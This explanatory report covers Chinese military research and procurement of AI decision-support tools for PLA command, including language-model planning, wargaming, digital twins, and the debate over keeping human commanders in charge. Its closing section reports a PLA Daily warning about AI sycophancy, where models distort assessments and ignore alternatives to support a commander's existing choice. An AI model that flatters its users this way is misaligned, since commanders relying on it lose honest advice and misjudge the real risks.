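CETC signed an agreement with the Strategic Support Force in July 2017 on training specialists and on joint research, as did two other state companies and six universities, according to a Taiwanese study, Wang Hsiu-wen's *原中共戰略支援部隊與產官學研技術合作策略之研究* (2024). The Strategic Support Force also had its own institutes, including the 57th in Chengdu, which works on communications and information systems, so the PLA can do some of its network research itself. CETC has also built the Blue Ocean Information Network for use at sea, which Exovera describes as a joint military and civilian system of satellites, drones, sensors and buoys. Neither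 Wang nor Exovera describes a role for CAEIT in this work.

### Is the approach Chinese or American?

Dahm (2024), in *China C4ISR and Counter-Intervention*, told a US congressional commission that the PLA's plan "copies a well-established U.S. military playbook". The plan is to blind and deafen the enemy, then pick off its isolated forces with long-range weapons. Chinese doctrine treats control of information as a condition for control of the air and sea. Jiang Zemin made the same point in 2002, when he chaired the Central Military Commission.

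Dahm's account is compatible with Lu's warning against copying American systems, because Dahm is writing about how the PLA means to fight, while Lu was writing about how China should design its equipment. A force can adopt an American plan of attack and carry it out with networks of its own design. Lu took all his examples of success from American and NATO wars, and he presented the three strike systems as something the Americans were already putting together. What Dahm calls the American playbook also closely resembles Lu's second kind of war, in which one side cripples the other's information systems and relies on missiles to do the damage.

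According to Dahm, PLA writers on doctrine in the early 2000s drew on Soviet and Chinese ideas as well as Western ones. He singles out Major General Dai Qingmin, who wrote more than sixty articles on the subject and promoted the combined use of cyber and electronic attack. Kania goes further and argues that the PLA "did not merely emulate" foreign militaries, although she thinks it probably modelled its joint data links on American and NATO ones.

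The best argument that China's approach differs from Western ones is its emphasis on surviving an attack. Kania sees more resilience and redundancy in the PLA's command systems than in the Western approaches the PLA studied. Dahm calls the PLA's network near China's coast "fortress-like" and advises the United States to build much more redundancy into its own network. Iraq and Libya had little chance of breaking the American network in the wars Lu analysed, but in a war between China and the United States, each side would try to break the other's network from the start.

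## How is AI entering command decision support?

Connecting more sensors to a command post gives its staff more reports than they can read. The PLA hopes that AI decision support will help, using software that assesses a situation and compares plans while a person makes the decision. Chinese researchers have published work on nearly every stage of command, and PLA units have asked companies for many of the same tools. There is much less evidence that commanders use these tools in operations, and CAEIT barely appears in the published research.

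### AI in the command cycle

The earlier example of a coastal radar and an unidentified ship shows what AI might do at each stage.

| Stage | What AI might do about the ship | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Merge reports | Match a radar track with a patrol's written message | Research, PLA requests, products on sale |
| Recognise objects | Identify the type of ship from a satellite image | PLA requests, products on sale |
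| Judge threat and intent | Estimate whether the ship is about to attack | Research in wargames, PLA requests for event prediction |
| Propose plans | Suggest sending a patrol boat or alerting a missile battery | Research, PLA requests, products on sale |
| Compare plans | Play out each plan in a simulation | Research, products on sale, a company's claim of PLA use |
| Draft orders | Write the patrol boat's order and mark its route on the map | Research |
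| Watch results | Check drone images for damage after a strike | A few PLA requests |

The evidence on PLA requests comes mainly from a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting more than buying finished equipment. The study could not cover secret requests.

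Computers were merging radar tracks long before language models existed. Language models can also work with text, such as a patrol's message or an intercepted conversation, in which the same ship may go by several names. *A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain* (Li, Liu and Zheng, 2025) uses them to pick out names and other entities in intelligence reports, a first step towards matching the reports. One PLA request was for "automatic correlation of multi-source intelligence based on target location".

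Most of the targeting requests concern finding, identifying and tracking objects. The PLA asked for software to identify submarines from sonar data, spot camouflaged people and help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter. Intent is harder to judge, because an image can show what a ship is but not what its captain plans to do. A partial solution is to learn normal traffic patterns and flag departures from them. In many requests, the PLA sought to describe routine shipping patterns using the identification signals ships broadcast. But a ship that leaves its usual route may be preparing an attack or just avoiding a storm.

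Language models have made the biggest difference to planning, which staff officers used to do almost entirely by hand. In *基于预训练大模型的行动方案生成方法*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Defense Technology had several models propose courses of action for a scenario called Tiger Claw. The team found the method robust and the plans consistent with the commander's intention. However, the models produced plans in different styles for the same task, and the style could affect the outcome. Whoever chooses the model therefore has some influence over the plan, probably without knowing it.

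*Decision Technology Based on Large Language Model for Wargame* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used a language model to plan in a wargame, where it beat elite game-playing programs. This is a stronger test of a plan than asking experts whether it looks sensible, because an opponent tries to defeat it. But the game has fixed rules, and a real enemy can do things that the game's designers did not include.

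According to Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, the National Defence University's Joint Operations College built a virtual commander to play the role of human commanders in simulations. It imitates a human commander, including the human's weaknesses. The college keeps it in the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a professional society, has begun to standardise this kind of software with its *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* (2025).

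The evidence of use is also strongest for simulation. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, another CSET study (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), reports that Beijing Magicode, a private company, advertises that various branches of the PLA use its virtual combat platforms for training and wargaming. This is a sales claim, and it concerns preparation for war more than decisions during one. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that some military pilot programs for systems built on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, were under way by October 2025.

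### How errors add up

Suppose that five stages, from merging reports to comparing plans, are each right 95 percent of the time and that their errors are independent. All five would be right about 77 percent of the time (0.95^5), so nearly one case in four would contain at least one error. For all five to be right 95 percent of the time, each stage would have to be right about 99 percent of the time.

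Real errors are rarely independent, since a condition such as fog might spoil several stages at once. The chain would be right 95 percent of the time if all five stages always failed on the same cases, and 75 percent of the time if no two ever failed together. The figure for independent errors is close to the worst case.

An early error can become convincing in ways the percentages do not measure. If the software takes a fishing boat for a frigate, the threat estimate and the plan may both be reasonable for a frigate. The commander then sees a consistent argument for attacking a fishing boat. A staff officer who checked every stage and caught half of the errors would raise the accuracy of each stage to 97.5 percent and of the whole chain to about 88 percent. But checking takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to use the software.

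### What CAEIT and other institutes have published

Searches of the open web found no paper by CAEIT authors from 2024 to 2026 on language models, planning or simulation for command. The searches did not cover the website of CAEIT's own journal, 中国电子科学研究院学报, where its engineers would be likely to write about AI in command. This is only weak evidence that CAEIT does little such work, because the journal may contain relevant papers and an institute with secret contracts has good reasons not to publish its results. The 2020 drone-swarm test remains the clearest public link between CAEIT and military autonomy.

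The closest published work from within CETC is *Retrieval-augmented Generation-based Decision Optimization Model for Satellite Mission Requirement Planning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from its Academy for Network and Communications in Shijiazhuang. One co-author belongs to a PLA unit in Shanghai. The paper describes a system that turns requests for satellite coverage into feasible tasks. A user enters a written request and map coordinates. The system then uses retrieval-augmented generation, searching a database for relevant knowledge and passing it to a language model. A separate module checks the constraints and produces plans that satisfy them, and feedback then updates the database.

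In tests, the system's decisions were right 90 percent of the time, 20 percentage points better than a system of hand-written rules and 9.8 points better than an older machine-learning model. This is a real improvement on a narrow task, where software can check many of the constraints exactly, such as whether a satellite can photograph a harbour at noon. Nobody can calculate a ship captain's intentions in the same way.

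*Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader design. A data middle platform is a shared layer that collects and organises data for many applications, so that each one does not need its own database. Qiu and two co-authors also worked on Aiwu, an earlier military model that Cui, Gao and colleagues (*Aiwu Large Model+*) developed at the Engineering University of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force responsible mainly for internal security. Defense One (2025) cites Aiwu as an example of China's effort to put AI into military planning and decision-making, but because it was developed at a People's Armed Police university, it is poor evidence of what PLA theatre commands use.

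Qiu and colleagues propose four uses for their command model and compare each with older methods. The model would put reports from different sources into a standard format for describing events. It would build a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links, such as "this ship belongs to that squadron". It would also draft plans from past cases, and extract positions and deployments for mapping software to draw.

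Qiu and colleagues write that the older methods for building knowledge graphs need a lot of manual work, but use little computing power, are accurate, and are easier to explain. The language model needs less preparation and adapts better to new subjects, but it can add redundant or conflicting facts, and can invent facts when it summarises events or writes plans. For planning, they found no effective earlier model to compare it with, only staff writing by hand. Their model can quickly produce several plans in the correct format, but they acknowledge that forces may not be able to carry the plans out.

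In one of Qiu and colleagues' sample answers, the model is asked how many steps there are in reaching a command decision. It lists five, but the fifth is carrying out the decision, which happens after the decision is reached. The answer is fluent and well organised, so an officer in a hurry might not notice the mistake. The paper was submitted in November 2024, and newer models may do better.

Another approach is to model the command system itself. *Research on digital twin for command and control system* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes building digital twins, which are computer models of particular real systems, kept up to date with data from those systems. An ordinary simulation does not need this constant connection. A digital twin of the coastal radar's command system could help the staff check whether tracks would still arrive in time if they moved the radar's link to a different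 relay.

A digital twin of a command system is harder to build than one of an aircraft, because it has to represent software, communications links and the behaviour of commanders rather than shape, materials and damage. Chen and colleagues propose steps towards such a twin and list the technologies it needs, including ways to model command and evaluate results. Their paper is a research plan and does not test a finished system. The first author specialises in the overall design of command information systems, a description that would fit an engineer at CAEIT or the 28th Institute equally well.

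### What the PLA buys, and from whom

McFaul and colleagues examined 2,857 public award notices and found that CETC won 90 AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024, more than any other state-owned company. In discussing CETC, they name its 54th Institute, which won seven contracts, and the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering (another name for the 28th Institute), which won five. They do not mention CAEIT in that discussion, but they credit subsidiaries' contracts to the parent company, so some of the 90 could be CAEIT's. Probasco and colleagues do not mention CAEIT in their account of decision support and targeting either, although requests for bids would not normally name the eventual supplier.

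The 28th's contracts are close to its traditional business. One, worth $5.1 million, was for an information system to combine and use large amounts of data. Another, worth $1.5 million, covered the overall and general-purpose modules of a big-data application. Both were large for this market, where state-owned companies' contracts averaged about $750,000.

Much of the other work went to companies with no declared state ownership. Among suppliers with at least two contracts, these companies won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions, although their contracts averaged only about $170,000. iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to a well-known speech-recognition company, won 20 contracts, including one for a decision-support system. Private companies also lead in sales of DeepSeek tools to the PLA, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

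If PLA units keep buying small tools from many companies, someone will have to make the tools work together. This would be a natural job for an overall design institute such as CAEIT. The award notices do not show whether anyone has given CAEIT the job, but they leave out secret contracts, where it would most likely appear.

### Can AI replace commanders?

On New Year's Eve 2024, PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, argued that AI lacks self-awareness and must remain a tool guided by human judgement, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). DT Next reports that the newspaper preferred a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". A drone that follows an ordered route fits this model, but much of the research on decision support reverses the roles by having a language model write the plan and a person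 approve or correct it.

PLA Daily has for years repeated the official position that a human commander must have the last word when forces use AI. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles for key phrases and found that 45 stated this position outright in 2018, compared with 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share stating the position grew only from 4.7 to 6.1 percent. Lim acknowledges that these counts show what the institution is willing to print, not what officers privately believe.

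PLA Daily's writers give two kinds of reason for keeping people in charge. One is that AI lacks certain abilities, such as originality, and this reason becomes weaker as models improve. The other is that only a human commander can answer for the risks of war, which better software does not change. Some senior PLA thinkers are already considering artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University discussed it in an article available in English as *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. Hu was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

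Lim argues that Xi Jinping is testing the official position. The purges have removed experienced commanders while the PLA is investing heavily in AI. By August 2026, only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission were filled. Xi holds one, and the other belongs to Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Lim suggests that Xi may be betting on technology to make up for the damage from the purges.

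The evidence for this motive is indirect. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA sees decision support as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. But the United States, Israel and Ukraine have developed similar tools, so buying them does not show that the PLA plans to replace its commanders. The contradiction Lim describes is real whether or not Xi intends it, because a force needs experienced people if it relies on human judgement to correct its software.

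Lim found almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders outright, but supporters of more automated decisions can argue for delegation instead. The newspaper's writers describe a progression in which people first take part in each decision, then supervise and can intervene, and finally let systems act alone within set limits. Some PLA requests already imply considerable delegation. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over more than 200 miles. No commander could approve every turn of 80 aircraft, so the software would have to make many small decisions itself.

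### Bad data, opaque advice and flattery

Chinese experts have long worried about the quality of the PLA's data. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 study of their writings, found concerns about how the PLA collects, manages and analyses data, and about its weak standards and testing. Language models reduce some of the data problem because they need fewer hand-labelled examples than older methods. For testing, *Preliminary exploration of test data analysis technology for intelligent system* (Jin and Bao, 2026) proposes combining language models with causal inference, which separates causes from coincidences. If a target recogniser fails on foggy days when the crew is also new, these methods could help show whether the fog or the crew caused the failures. The proposal is at an early stage.

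Better analysis cannot correct reports that officers have falsified. Lim found about 340 PLA Daily articles that link AI to data quality, but none that connect the purges to false reporting inside the PLA and then to bad data for AI. An officer who has watched superiors disappear has a reason to exaggerate a unit's readiness, and the exaggeration will enter planning software as fact. Software that works mainly from radar or sonar data depends less on people's honesty. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission responded with disciplinary rules against false war-preparedness and fabricated training results, but Lim expects fear of discipline to make officers lie.

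Opaque advice is easier to tackle with engineering. *An Interpretable Wargame Situation Prediction Method Based on Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that predicts how a wargame will develop and helps explain its predictions. The software represents the game as a network of different kinds of objects and relationships. A commander who can see that a warning depends mostly on one doubtful sighting can ask for another look before acting. Such an explanation shows what influenced the software, but the sighting may still be wrong.

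The official remedy for over-reliance is to leave the decision with the commander, but this works less well if the software tells commanders what they want to hear. In June 2026 PLA Daily published a warning about AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users even when the users are wrong. Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reports that the article traced the problem to how developers train models, including their use of human feedback. The article warned that such systems would distort assessments and ignore alternatives to support a choice the commander had already made, and called for action to prevent this.

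Asking several models for plans might help, since Yan and colleagues found that different models suggest different plans. But the models may all recommend the commander's favoured plan if their inputs reveal it. As a simple precaution, the staff could ask for alternatives before the commander states a preference.
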